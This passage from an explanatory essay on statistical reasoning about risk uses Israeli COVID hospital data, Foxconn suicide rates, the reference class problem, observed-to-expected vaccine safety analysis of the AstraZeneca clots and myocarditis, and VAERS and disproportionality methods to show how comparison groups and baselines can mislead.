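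Similarly, HeraldNet reports that on 15 August 2021 Israel had 301 fully vaccinated people and 214 unvaccinated people in hospital with severe COVID-19, so 58% of these patients were vaccinated. Mind Matters' *COVID-19, Bayes’ Rule, and Simpson’s paradox* (2021) describes two mistakes readers could make with these figures. The first is to confuse the share of patients who were vaccinated with a vaccinated person's risk of severe illness. Dividing by population avoids this mistake and gives 53 severe cases per million vaccinated people and 164 per million unvaccinated, a reduction of 67.5%. The second is to accept that reduction without considering age.

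The biostatistician Jeffrey Morris split the data at age 50 and discussed the results in *What do new Israeli data say about effect of vaccines & boosters*.

| Age | Severe cases among the vaccinated | Severe cases among the unvaccinated | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 11 (3 per million) | 43 (39 per million) | 91.8% |
| Over 50 | 290 (136 per million) | 171 (919 per million) | 85.2% |
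| Everyone | 301 (53 per million) | 214 (164 per million) | 67.5% |

The overall reduction is smaller than the reduction in either age group because the vaccinated population was older. About 38% of vaccinated people were over 50, compared with 14% of unvaccinated people, and unvaccinated people over 50 had 24 times the risk of younger ones. If the unvaccinated population had had the same mix of ages as the vaccinated population, its rate would have been about 370 per million instead of 164, and the overall reduction would have been 86%.

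Splitting the data at age 50 does not remove all the confounding. A 90-year-old and a 51-year-old are in the same group, and vaccinated and unvaccinated people may differ in their health or behaviour. The Algemeiner's *Israeli Doctors Find Severe COVID-19 Breakthrough Cases Mostly in Older, Sicker Patients* (2021) suggests that illness mattered as well as age. Morris's data were also a snapshot of people who were seriously ill on one day, so they were more likely to include patients with long illnesses than those who recovered or died quickly.

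Splitting the groups by more factors can make a comparison worse. If a sleeping tablet kills people by raising their blood pressure, comparing users and non-users with the same blood pressure would hide the harm. Age is a suitable factor to adjust for because it affects both vaccination and illness, and the vaccine cannot change it. An analyst cannot tell from the figures alone whether a factor is a confounder or a step between the cause and the harm, and also needs to know how the harm comes about.

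### The Foxconn suicides

In 2010, 18 young workers attempted suicide at the Chinese factories of Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, and 14 of them died. The company answered that its suicide rate was below the national rate of 23 per 100,000 people a year, an estimate that researchers had published in 2002. Its spokesman, Liu Kun, emphasised that it had more than a million employees in China.

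The rate depends on which workers the denominator includes. StatsChat's *All suicides are tragic* (2011) uses a total workforce of 1.2 million, which gives 1.2 suicides per 100,000. SACOM (2010), a Hong Kong labour group, put the workforce at over 800,000, including some 300,000 on one campus in Shenzhen. If all 14 suicides had been among workers on that campus, the rate would be 4.7 per 100,000. Global Dialogue, a sociology magazine, gives a Shenzhen workforce of 500,000, which would make the rate 2.8.

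Estimates of China's suicide rate vary just as much. StatsChat found figures from 6.6 to 30.3 per 100,000. Even the highest estimate of Foxconn's rate is below the lowest national estimate, so the company's claim seems to hold whichever estimates are used.

The national population is a poor comparison group because it includes old people and people too ill to work, while the Foxconn workers who attempted suicide were aged 17 to 25. Chan (2022) notes in *The Foxconn Suicide Express* that most of the company's employees were migrants from the countryside. A better baseline would be the suicide rate among young migrants with jobs elsewhere. If that rate were 2 per 100,000, a workforce of 300,000 would have about 6 suicides a year, and the probability of 14 or more by chance would be about 0.4%. With a workforce of 500,000, the expected number would be 10 and the probability about 14%. If the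 baseline were 5 per 100,000, there would be no excess with either workforce size.

The numerators also differ. The national rate covers suicides anywhere, but the Foxconn count includes only publicly known deaths at the company's sites. It could miss workers who died at home or after leaving the job, so the true rate among employees could be higher.

Changing the period can reverse the comparison. Global Dialogue counts 13 suicides by May 2010, though the total may include people who survived their attempts. If all 13 worked on the 300,000-person campus, the five-month count would be an annual rate of about 10 per 100,000, above the lowest national estimate. But choosing those months because they contained the cluster is the Texas sharpshooter fallacy.

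A rate below the national average would not settle whether the company bore any responsibility. Working conditions could still have contributed to some of the deaths, because the workers' rate might have been even lower under better conditions. The suicides at France Télécom raised a similar dispute.

### The reference class problem

A Foxconn worker was a resident of China, a young adult, a migrant and a factory employee, and each of these groups had its own suicide rate. The reference class is the group whose frequency someone uses as the probability for a particular case. Every case belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and the difficulty of choosing between them is called the reference class problem.

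The logician John Venn described the problem of choosing between comparison groups in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He supposed that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption, now called tuberculosis. A doctor deciding whether to send a consumptive Englishman there would draw opposite conclusions from the two frequencies. Even together, they do not determine the frequency for people who belong to both groups. If consumptive Englishmen are a small part of each group, Madeira could help all of them or none.

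IATA reports that its member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, while airlines registered in Africa had 7.86. An African airline that belongs to IATA is in both groups, and neither rate shows the risk for such airlines.

The reference class problem affects the theory that a probability is simply a frequency in a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects the main rival theories, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Some versions of these theories avoid the problem, but he thinks they do so by failing to explain why probability should guide anyone's decisions. A person may be free to believe that the risk of a flight is one in a million, but that belief is useful for making decisions only if something about the world supports it.

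Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The passenger has one risk of dying given that she is flying, another given that she is flying with a particular airline, and so on, but no unconditional risk. These risks do not contradict one another, but Hájek accepts that his solution does not settle which one she should act on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) makes the same point about medicine, where calling a patient's probability a degree of belief does not show which facts about the patient should determine it.

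The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist. This is sensible because a 30-year-old learns little from a death rate that includes people of 90. But a narrower class contains fewer events. The African rate comes from only seven accidents, so allowing for chance, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 16 per million flights. Dividing those seven accidents between IATA members and non-members would leave too few to estimate separate rates reliably. Adding earlier years would supply more accidents, but flying may have been more dangerous then. African airlines had 12.13 accidents per million flights in 2024. Reichenbach's rule also leaves open how much data is enough, and what to do when two classes overlap and neither is narrower.

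Statistical model selection is one way to decide when a class is too narrow. A University of Kent blog post describes a proposal by the legal scholar Edward Cheng to choose reference classes in court with Akaike's information criterion. A model scores better under this criterion the more closely it fits the data, and worse for each extra number that must be estimated. Giving men and women separate death rates, for example, adds one number, so the split is better under the criterion only if it raises the natural logarithm of the likelihood (the probability of the data under the model) by more than 1.

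Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women take the sleeping tablet for a year and 40 of them die. If 23 are men and 17 are women, separate rates raise the logarithm by 0.45, so the criterion favours a single rate. If 25 are men and 15 are women, separate rates raise it by 1.26, so the criterion favours separate rates. But a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time even if the risks were equal. The criterion selects for good predictions on average, so it can separate groups with equal risks or combine groups with different risks. It also compares only the classes that people have proposed and collected data on.

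Another approach is to choose the class that fits the decision. A traveller deciding whether to drive 300 miles needs the risk of long drives on the roads she would use, not of all car journeys. A factory manager deciding whether to change working conditions needs to compare the factory's suicide rate with the rate among similar workers under different conditions, rather than with the national rate. This narrows the choice but does not settle whether the traveller should use the rate for all drivers, drivers of her age or sober drivers of her age.

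Trying several reasonable classes to see whether the decision changes is often more useful. The decision stays the same for the 300-mile trip, because flying is safer than driving even for someone with a tenth of the average driving risk. For Foxconn, baselines of 2 and 5 suicides per 100,000 lead to different conclusions, so the manager would need better data on young migrant workers. People who benefit from a particular answer can also pick a class that favors it, as a company does when it divides deaths at a few factories by its entire workforce. Choosing the classes before seeing the results makes this harder to do.

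## How many events would have happened anyway?

The comparison group's baseline rate shows how many events to expect if the suspected product has no effect. Observed-to-expected analysis compares that number with the number of events that occurred. As the physician Steven Black said in Infection Control Today's *Avoiding Panic in Pandemic Flu Vaccine Campaigns* (2009), "bad things happen to people every day". A mass vaccination campaign reaches millions of people within weeks, so some of them will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence. Vaccine regulators therefore rely on observed-to-expected analysis.

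### Working out the expected number

As the swine flu vaccination campaign was starting, Black, Eskola and colleagues (2009), in *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety*, calculated how many cases of certain conditions would be expected even without the vaccine. One was Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Cases had risen after a swine flu vaccination campaign in the United States in 1976–77, so new reports were bound to cause alarm.

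The analyst begins by defining the event, usually with the diagnosis codes that hospitals record. These codes are often wrong. When investigators studying the 1992–94 flu vaccines checked the medical records behind the codes for Guillain-Barré syndrome, they judged that 31% of the patients did not have it. The observed and expected numbers therefore need to use the same definition. If the investigators had removed the false cases among vaccinated people but taken their baseline from unchecked codes, the expected number would have been about 45% too high, which could hide a real excess.

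The analyst then chooses a risk window, the period after vaccination in which the vaccine could plausibly cause the event. A longer window includes more coincidental cases, but one that is too short misses harms that take time to appear. Black and colleagues used windows of one day, one week and six weeks.

The expected number follows by multiplication:

expected number = baseline rate × people vaccinated × length of the window in years

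Ten million people observed for six weeks add up to about 1.15 million person-years. The British baseline was 1.87 cases per 100,000 person-years, so 21.5 of them would develop Guillain-Barré syndrome within six weeks even if the vaccine were harmless. About 3.6 of those cases would occur in the first week.

*The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2013) gives 7.71 expected cases for the same number of people and the same window, which corresponds to a baseline of 0.67 per 100,000 person-years. A table in the same article gives 11.74 because it uses a higher rate found among men in cities. Age can change the expected number even more. In Finland, the rate ranged from 0.18 per 100,000 person-years among boys under 18 to 10.13 among men aged 65 and over, so the expected number for ten million people could be 2 or 116, depending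 on the group. Some of Finland's high rates may reflect unchecked codes, but a campaign that starts with the elderly needs a baseline for the elderly.

The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of events seen divided by the number expected, and its confidence interval shows which underlying ratios are compatible with the observed count, given chance variation. Suppose 30 of the ten million people develop the syndrome within six weeks. With the British baseline, the ratio is 1.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 2.0, so the vaccine may have had no effect on the risk. With the Chinese baseline of 0.67, the ratio is 3.9, with an interval from 2.6 to 5.6, which would be a serious warning. These intervals reflect chance variation in the 30 cases but not uncertainty in the baseline.

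An observed number far below the expected one suggests a problem with the comparison. In 2006 Israel interrupted its flu vaccination campaign after four people died within 24 hours of an injection. All four were at high risk because of their age and illnesses, and more than one in 1,000 such patients die every week. According to Black and colleagues, about 20 coincidental deaths might have been expected within 24 hours of vaccination. The four deaths were therefore no evidence against the vaccine, but they were not much evidence in its favour either. If the expected number was 20, the probability of four or fewer deaths is about 1 in 59,000. Either most of the deaths went unreported, or doctors had avoided vaccinating people who were close to death.

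Wang and colleagues discuss four deaths reported after a Chinese flu vaccine. They expect about 11 sudden cardiac deaths within a day of vaccination among ten million people, and conclude that the vaccine is safe. Coincidence could easily explain four deaths, but Wang and colleagues overlook that four reports are weak evidence of how many deaths there were.

### The AstraZeneca clots

On 10 March 2021 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) noted four cases of blood clots, one fatal, in people who had received the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine from a single batch in Austria. Hunter's *Thrombosis after covid-19 vaccination* reports that Denmark suspended the vaccine the next day after a death there, and that several other countries followed. Full Fact's *Unevidenced claims about the AstraZeneca vaccine on social media* records a total of 30 reported clots by 10 March.

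The statistician David Spiegelhalter responded by comparing the 30 reports with an expected number. The science writer Tom Chivers made the same argument with a later count of 37. About five million people in Europe had received the vaccine, and about one person in 1,000 has a clot each year. Chivers (2021) therefore expected 5,000 clots a year among them, or nearly 100 a week, even if the vaccine was harmless. He saw "absolutely no good reason" to link the vaccine to clots and called the suspensions stupid.

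The arithmetic was correct, but the two numbers were not comparable, because the expected number covered every clot and the observed number only reported ones. If the five million people were observed for an average of two weeks, about 190 clots would have occurred by coincidence. Thirty reports would match that if 16% of clots were reported to regulators. If only 5% were, there were 600 clots, about three times the expected number. Chivers noticed that there were surprisingly few reports and suggested that many patients had not connected their clots with the vaccine. That is probably right, but it also means that the low count was not reassuring.

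Counting all clots together also hid a rare type, cerebral venous sinus thrombosis, which is a clot in the veins that drain blood from the brain. Hunter gives its baseline rate as about 15 cases per million people a year, or one or two a week among five million people. Ten extra cases in a week would multiply the number of these clots by about eight but raise the total number of clots by only 10%, which is within ordinary random variation.

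The EMA's safety committee examined the rare types of clot separately. AFMPS, the Belgian medicines agency, summarised the committee's findings on 18 March, when about 20 million people in the UK and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine. The 469 reports of clots of all kinds were fewer than expected. But 12 people under 50 had developed brain-vein clots, where 1.35 were expected. Another five had clots in many blood vessels at once, where fewer than one was expected. The committee saw no similar imbalance among older people.

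If 1.35 was the right expected number, the probability of seeing 12 or more cases by chance was about 1 in 45 million. Missing reports could not explain the excess, because they would make the observed number too low. Incomplete reports can therefore reveal a harm even when they are too incomplete to rule one out.

The baseline was a weaker point. Chivers later quoted a rate of 2 to 5 brain-vein clots per million, well below Hunter's 15. If the EMA's expected number was too low by a factor of three, the probability of a coincidence that size rises to about 1 in 1,000, and a regulator watching 1,000 rare conditions would expect to see one.

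Medical details made coincidence much less likely. Hunter points out that almost no cases had followed the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, a comparison that needs no historical baseline. Many patients also had low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, which is unusual with clots in the brain's veins. In two published case series, every patient had high levels of an antibody that also appears in a known reaction to heparin, a drug that prevents clots, but none of these patients had taken heparin. StatsChat's *Why the concern about vaccine blood clotting?* (2021) explains that much of the concern arose because the illness was unexpected and poorly understood.

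On 8 April Chivers wrote in UnHerd (2021) that he had been "wrong, and overconfident". He still believed that the suspensions had caused more deaths than they prevented, by reducing confidence in an effective vaccine, but he accepted that the regulators had not simply made a numerical mistake.

Full Fact's *What's going on with the AstraZeneca vaccine?* (2021) gives the UK total by 31 March as 79 reports of clots with low platelets after 20.2 million doses, or about one in 250,000, with 19 deaths among those patients. It also compares harm with benefit for people in their twenties: vaccinating 100,000 of them would cause about 1.1 of these clots and, at that month's low infection rates, prevent about 0.8 intensive care admissions over 16 weeks. The UK's vaccination committee advised offering adults under 30 a different vaccine where one was available. The advice for people in their sixties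 did not change, because the clots were about a fifth as common in that group and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to them.

### Clots in national health records

Health records avoid the problem of voluntary reporting, because hospitals record clots whether or not anyone suspects the vaccine. *Arterial events, venous thromboembolism, thrombocytopenia, and bleeding after vaccination with Oxford-AstraZeneca ChAdOx1-S* (Pottegård, Lund and colleagues, 2021) covers 281,264 people aged 18 to 65 in Denmark and Norway, followed for 28 days after their first dose. The expected numbers of events came from the general population before the pandemic, matched for age and sex. Some of the counts in this table come from an editorial by Perera and Fletcher.

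| Event | Observed | Expected | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial events, such as heart attacks | 83 | 86 | 0.97 (0.77 to 1.20) |
| All clots in veins | 59 | 30 | 1.97 (1.50 to 2.54) |
| Brain-vein clots only | 7 | 0.35 | 20.25 (8.14 to 41.73) |
| Deaths from any cause | 15 | 44 | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.57) |

The interval for brain-vein clots is wide because there were only seven cases. Chance alone could produce seven cases if the underlying average were anywhere from about 2.8 to 14.4. Dividing those limits by the expected 0.35 cases gives ratios of about 8 and 42. Even the lower limit is a large relative increase, but the absolute excess was 2.5 cases per 100,000 people vaccinated, compared with 11 per 100,000 for all clots in veins.

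The low number of deaths suggests that the baseline was a poor match. A vaccine could hardly have prevented two-thirds of all deaths among working-age people within a month. Most of the recipients were health and social care workers, who have to be fairly healthy to do their jobs. But The BMJ's *Thrombosis and bleeding after the Oxford-AstraZeneca covid-19 vaccination* notes that the gap in deaths is larger than earlier studies of healthy workers would predict. If these workers were also less prone to clots than the general population, the true ratios for clots were higher than the table shows.

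Doctors who had heard about the clots may also have looked harder for them in vaccinated patients, which would have biased the ratios upward. This could explain part of the doubling in ordinary clots, but hardly a twentyfold excess of a life-threatening condition. Perera and Fletcher report that a separate analysis with comparison data from the pandemic gave similar results. That makes a general change in diagnosis since 2019 a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out extra attention to vaccinated people in particular.

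Later studies had conflicting results for the ordinary clots. *Thrombosis and thrombocytopenia after vaccination against and infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Catalonia* reported 39 people with deep vein clots after a first AstraZeneca dose, compared with 43 expected, and 24 with clots in the lungs, compared with 30 expected. *First-dose ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccines and thrombocytopenic, thromboembolic and hemorrhagic events* found more clots than expected among younger adults in Scotland, but its main analysis, which compared patients with more closely matched people, did not show this excess.

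The largest of these studies with an unvaccinated comparison group covered 46 million adults in England. *Association of COVID-19 vaccines ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 with major venous, arterial* (Whiteley, Ip and colleagues, 2022) found a relative rate of 0.97 (confidence interval 0.90 to 1.05) for clots in veins among people under 70, after adjusting for age, deprivation, medical history and other factors.

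Another English study, *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing*, used a self-controlled design. It compared each patient's risk shortly after vaccination with the same patient's risk at other times, so lasting differences between people, such as sex or chronic illness, could not distort the result. Among 29 million vaccinated people, it found an increased risk of clots in veins after the AstraZeneca vaccine, though the University of Oxford's *Covid-19, not vaccination, presents biggest blood clot risks* (2021) reports that infection raised the risk much more.

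The evidence on clots in the brain's veins is more consistent. *Thrombosis and thrombocytopenia after vaccination against and infection with SARS-CoV-2* reports 12 more cases than the 4 expected after a first AstraZeneca dose in the UK. A self-controlled study of three Nordic countries, *Analysis of Thromboembolic and Thrombocytopenic Events After the AZD1222, BNT162b2, and MRNA-1273*, also found an increase.

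The size of the increase is much less certain. Whiteley and colleagues found a relative rate of 2.27 among people under 70 and between 0.9 and 3 extra cases per million, depending on age and sex. The Danish and Norwegian estimate was 25 extra cases per million, with a confidence interval starting at 9. Whiteley and colleagues counted only patients whose main reason for admission was the clot, which may have missed some. They also stopped counting on 18 March 2021, before publicity could greatly affect diagnosis. The Danish and Norwegian estimate may be too high because cases in those countries had helped to raise the alarm. If some of the study's seven cases were among them, the study partly tested a suspicion on the data that had prompted it, and its confidence interval does not account for this.

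Perera and Fletcher question whether the ordinary baseline was the right comparison, because a person who refuses a vaccine during a pandemic may catch the disease. They cite an estimate of 4.3 brain-vein clots per 100,000 infections, compared with 2.5 per 100,000 vaccinations. On those figures, even a vaccine that stopped every infection would cause more of these clots than it prevented unless at least 58% of unvaccinated people eventually caught the virus. But COVID-19 kills people in many other ways, so this calculation covers only a small part of the decision. A baseline without infection is suitable for finding out whether the vaccine causes clots, but not for deciding whether to have it.

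### Myocarditis and the square-root rule

Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, was easier to detect after the Pfizer and Moderna mRNA vaccines. CIDRAP's *The COVID vaccine myocarditis signal was real but is now resolved*, an opinion article from March 2026, gives CDC figures from a network of US health systems. Among people aged 12 to 39, there were about 38 cases per million second doses of the original vaccine within seven days. The article gives a baseline of less than 2 per million without stating the period, but the comparison makes sense only if that is also seven days. The rate was highest among boys aged 16 and 17, so the average for the whole group understates their risk.

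An excess usually has to reach about two standard deviations, or twice the square root of the expected number, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Thirty-six extra cases among a million vaccinated people would therefore be easy to detect for a rare condition but not for a common one. In this table, the expected numbers of clots and arterial events come from Whiteley and colleagues' rates before vaccination, and the expected number of miscarriages comes from Black and colleagues.

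| Event and window | Expected per million people | Square root | 36 extra cases, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myocarditis, 7 days | 2 | 1.4 | 25 |
| Clots in veins, 28 days | 107 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Arterial events, 28 days | 419 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Miscarriage, 7 days, among pregnant women | 2,780 | 53 | 0.7 |

A vaccine that caused 36 extra miscarriages per million pregnant women would harm as many people per million as one that caused 36 extra cases of myocarditis, but nobody would notice the extra miscarriages in the total. The excess becomes easier to detect as more women are vaccinated, because it grows in proportion to their number, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. The extra miscarriages would equal two standard deviations of that variation once about 8.6 million pregnant women had been vaccinated.

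But more data does not correct an error in the baseline. If the expected number of miscarriages were wrong by 1.3%, the error would be as large as the excess. Black and colleagues collected rates ranging from 12% of pregnancies in the UK to nearly 16% in an American study, and they warn that their own estimate is probably too high because women do not get vaccinated evenly throughout pregnancy.

The square-root rule is unreliable when the expected number is very small. If 0.35 brain-vein clots are expected, two cases would be 2.8 standard deviations above that number, which sounds conclusive, but the exact Poisson probability of two or more cases is about 5%.

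The combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes immune thrombocytopenia, a shortage of platelets, in about 2.6 of every 100,000 children who receive it. Wormsbecker, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Demonstration of background rates of three conditions of interest*, calculated that this amounts to 3.5 cases a year among one-year-olds in the Canadian province of Ontario, out of about 25 from all causes. A yearly count of about 25 typically varies by about 5, its square root, so the cases caused by the vaccine would not stand out from normal variation. Counting only the cases that occur within a narrower risk window after vaccination can make such a small excess visible.

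But the extra cases usually occur within six weeks of vaccination. If the other 21.5 are spread evenly over the year, only about 2.5 would fall within six weeks of a child's injection. The 3.5 extra cases would then be 2.2 standard deviations above the expected number, and five years of data would raise that to about 5. Ontario could not run this analysis on the hospital database that Wormsbecker and colleagues used, because it contains no vaccination records. The province requires certain health care providers to report adverse events after vaccination, but the reports for 2015 and 2016 included no cases of low platelets after a measles vaccine.

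Myocarditis was much rarer after later mRNA vaccines. CIDRAP reports about 2 cases per million doses for the 2022–23 vaccine, 5 for 2023–24 and 2 for 2024–25, none of them a statistically significant excess. The article concludes that the problem has gone away. The figures do rule out a rate near the original 38 per million, but a small excess would be hard to detect. If the baseline were 2 cases per million doses, five or more cases would occur by chance in about 5% of samples of a million doses. If a vaccine raised the rate from 2 to 3 per million, the excess would reach two standard deviations only after about eight million doses.

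### How often the method is wrong

A large excess can also come entirely from a bad baseline. In England, Whiteley and colleagues found that people under 70 had 3.21 times the rate of ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked artery) in the four weeks after an AstraZeneca dose. Adjusting for age, illness and other factors reduced the ratio to 0.90. England had vaccinated older and sicker people first, and they were more likely to have strokes anyway. For brain-vein clots, the same adjustment reduced the ratio only from 2.81 to 2.27.

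In *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2021) measured how common such errors are by testing the method on outcomes for which they knew the right answer. They used data from four large US databases on vaccines against swine flu, seasonal flu, human papillomavirus (HPV) and the virus that causes chickenpox and shingles. They took their baselines from the same months of the previous year.

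The researchers used 93 conditions that the vaccines could not plausibly cause as harmless outcomes. To create harms of a known size, they added enough simulated cases of these conditions to multiply the rate in the 28 days after vaccination by 1.5, 2 or 4. A statistical test with the usual 5% threshold should raise a false alarm for about 5% of harmless outcomes, but most of their analyses did so for between 20% and 100%.

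The simplest, unadjusted version of the method missed at most 10% of the simulated harms, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 30% for the HPV vaccine in one database to 100% for both flu vaccines in another. Its 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true ratio 95% of the time, did so at most 51% of the time. The method was better at ranking outcomes than at estimating their ratios. In every analysis, a simulated harm had at least an 80% chance of producing a higher ratio than a harmless outcome.

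Adjusting the baseline for age and sex helped in some cases, but 12 of 13 analyses still raised false alarms for at least 40% of harmless outcomes. Li and colleagues also tried starting the baseline period at a doctor's visit. People who get vaccinated are usually in contact with a doctor or nurse, who may notice and record other conditions. An ordinary baseline includes long periods without such contact. For the swine flu vaccine, this change cut false alarms from 100% to 50% in one database but raised them from 50% to 80% in another. Combining it with adjustment for age and sex worked better. For the HPV vaccine, false alarms fell from 70% to 30% in one database, but the share of missed harms rose from 10% to 20% in another.

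Calibration, which corrects for the errors found among harmless outcomes, had the largest effect. It reduced false alarms to about the intended 5%, but in every analysis it also made the method miss more of the simulated harms. An analyst who cannot tell a modest harm from the method's usual error has to accept either false alarms or missed harms.

An uncalibrated analysis is therefore better at ruling out harm from a vaccine than at establishing it. Suppose it raises an alarm for 90% of the outcomes the vaccine causes and 50% of those it doesn't. An alarm then multiplies the odds that the vaccine causes an outcome by only 1.8, while the absence of an alarm divides them by 5. A regulator can reasonably use such a method to decide what to investigate. A ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence of harm, but errors of the usual size are unlikely to produce a ratio of 20.

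This reassurance also takes time: the method could detect the simulated harms after one or two months for flu vaccines, which millions of people receive within a few weeks, but took up to nine months for vaccines with slower uptake. The test covered only harms that raised the overall rate of a diagnosis by at least half. Ten extra brain-vein clots on top of 100 clots of all kinds would raise the overall clot rate by a tenth, so an analysis of the broad category could easily miss them.

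## What can voluntary reports show when exposure is unknown?

Clinical trials are too small to find most rare harms. Morris (2025), in *The Complementary Components of the U.S. Vaccine Safety Monitoring System*, calculates the limits of a vaccine trial with 20,000 people in each group. If an event normally affects one person in 10,000, the trial would be likely to detect an increase only if the vaccine made the event about seven times as common. Reliably detecting a doubling of a one-in-100,000 event would take more than 2.5 million people in each group. Regulators therefore also rely on spontaneous reports, which anyone in the country can submit outside a planned study. These reports do not record how many other people had the same product and stayed well.

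### What VAERS and FAERS collect

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have run since 1990, takes reports from patients, relatives, doctors and manufacturers. The agencies encourage people to report an event after vaccination even if they are unsure that the vaccine caused it. Manufacturers must by law report every adverse event they learn of, and health workers must report certain events whether or not they think the vaccine caused them. The FDA runs a similar system for drugs, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS).

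VAERS staff ask for medical records in some serious cases, but Morris notes that they do not verify every serious report and rarely follow up minor ones. In *Is the US's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System broken?*, a 2023 investigation for The BMJ, Block writes that VAERS went from nearly 60,000 reports a year before the pandemic to a million in 2021, and that almost one in five of the later reports met the definition of serious. A 2015 CDC article had suggested that the agency could request records for only a few thousand serious cases a year.

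Block also found that the public VAERS database contains only the initial reports. Staff keep corrections and later diagnoses in a private system. Officials say this protects patients' confidentiality, but the FDA does update the public version of FAERS. One doctor reported that a seven-year-old patient had a cardiac arrest after a COVID-19 vaccination. The boy later died, and the doctor told the FDA, but the public entry still listed him as a hospital admission, so a count of deaths from the public file would not have included him.

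VAERS, which CDC calls an early-warning system, is meant to find signals, which are patterns in reports that need investigation but do not themselves establish a cause. The FDA warns against using FAERS reports to calculate how often an event occurs. Morris explains why the same limit applies to VAERS: nobody reliably knows the number of true cases or the number of people at risk, and the database has no unvaccinated group for comparison.

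Multiplying the number of reports by a fixed factor does not show how many people a vaccine has harmed. Morris often sees claims that multiply the VAERS total by 100 to get that number. The factor comes from a remark in a 2010 report that fewer than 1% of vaccine adverse events reach the system. The figure was not measured in that report, and it covered trivial events such as a sore arm. For serious conditions, the share of cases reported is much higher and varies widely. A comparison with health records put it at 13% to 76% for Guillain-Barré syndrome, depending on the vaccine, and at 13% to 27% for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. A hundred reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome could therefore represent between about 130 and 770 cases. Even the correct factor would give only the number of cases after vaccination, including those that would have happened anyway.

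Reports can also cluster soon after vaccination even when the vaccine did not cause the events. In one early analysis that Morris cites, 45% of reported events had occurred on the day of vaccination and another 20% on the next day. Sore arms and fainting would be expected that soon, but reports of sunburn and toothache cluster in the same way. People are more likely to connect an illness with a vaccine, and to report it, when it occurs soon after the injection. Cases spread evenly over six weeks could therefore produce a cluster of reports in the first few days.

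### When more reports mean better reporting

Nearly half of all the reports VAERS had received since 1990 arrived in 2021. There was also a huge vaccination campaign and intense publicity that year, and Google searches for "VAERS" rose almost a hundredfold. Morris shows that reports of sunburn, toothache, abnormal dreams and X-rays of limbs also rose, often by a factor of ten or more. The vaccines did not cause the sunburn, so a similar rise in reports of another condition is weak evidence that they caused that condition.

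Reporting can also be too low because nobody has yet recognised a harm. An intensive care doctor whom Block interviewed said that the FDA does not name a new reaction because few reports mention it, and doctors do not report it because the FDA has not named it. If the FDA then recognised the reaction, reports would surge without any change in the number of cases.

Hospitals have the same difficulty with their own incident systems, in which staff record falls, medication errors and other mishaps. Woodward (2026), in *Myths related to incident reporting*, recalls that hospitals heard from the start that more reports meant a good reporting culture, which in turn meant a safe hospital. This makes some sense, because staff who fear punishment keep quiet. Woodward also describes workers using the report form as a threat against one another. A hospital that ends such threats should expect its count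 to rise even as its patients become safer.

Woodward, a patient safety specialist, nevertheless doubts the rule. Hospitals that know inspectors welcome reports can file more of them just to raise the total, and she says that managers aim for the middle of the league table, where they attract the least attention. A rising count may also mean that a hospital keeps having the same accidents without learning from them. Most reports come from nurses and concern events that are easy to report, such as falls and pressure sores, so a small number of reported diagnostic errors is weak evidence of how often doctors make them.

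She argues from experience rather than from a comparison of hospitals, but her argument explains why neither a high nor a low total of reports shows how safe a hospital is. A hospital could learn more by having reviewers read a random sample of patients' records. If they found 50 falls and staff had reported 20 of them, the reporting fraction for falls would be 40%. Repeating the review a year later would show whether falls or the willingness to report them had changed.

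### Using other reports as the denominator

Disproportionality analysis uses the number of reports about a product in place of the unknown number of users. The analyst checks whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of those reports, such as liver failure among reports about the sleeping tablet in this invented database.

| | Liver failure | Other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
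| Sleeping tablet | 40 (a) | 1,960 (b) | 2,000 |
| All other drugs | 490 (c) | 97,510 (d) | 98,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is

PRR = (a ÷ (a + b)) ÷ (c ÷ (c + d))

Liver failure accounts for 2% of the reports about the tablet and 0.5% of the reports about other drugs, so the PRR is 4. Morris describes a common screening rule that flags a product-event pair if the PRR is above 2, there are more than three reports, and the chi-squared value is above 4, which is roughly the usual 5% significance threshold. The chi-squared value here is about 84, so the tablet easily qualifies.

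The method is useful because the number of users cancels out. If ten times as many people took the tablet, a and b would both be about ten times as large and the PRR would stay at 4. Publicity that doubled every kind of report about the tablet would cancel out too. But for the same reason, the PRR doesn't measure absolute risk. It could be 4 whether the tablet caused liver failure in one user in 1,000 or one in a million.

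Publicity about one particular event can inflate the PRR. If a television programme about the tablet and liver failure doubled the number of those reports to 80, the PRR would rise to nearly 8 even if liver failure had become no more common. Differences between the people who use each product can also distort the PRR. Morris gives the example of heart attacks, which should appear more often in reports about the shingles vaccine, given mainly to older adults, than in reports about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, given mainly to children.

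Reports of one harm can also mask another. If the tablet made people drowsy and they sent in 6,000 more reports, liver failure would fall to 0.5% of the tablet's reports and its PRR would fall to 1. The same number of patients would have liver failure, but the screening rule would no longer flag it. A drug that doubled the rate of every adverse event would have a PRR of about 1 for each one.

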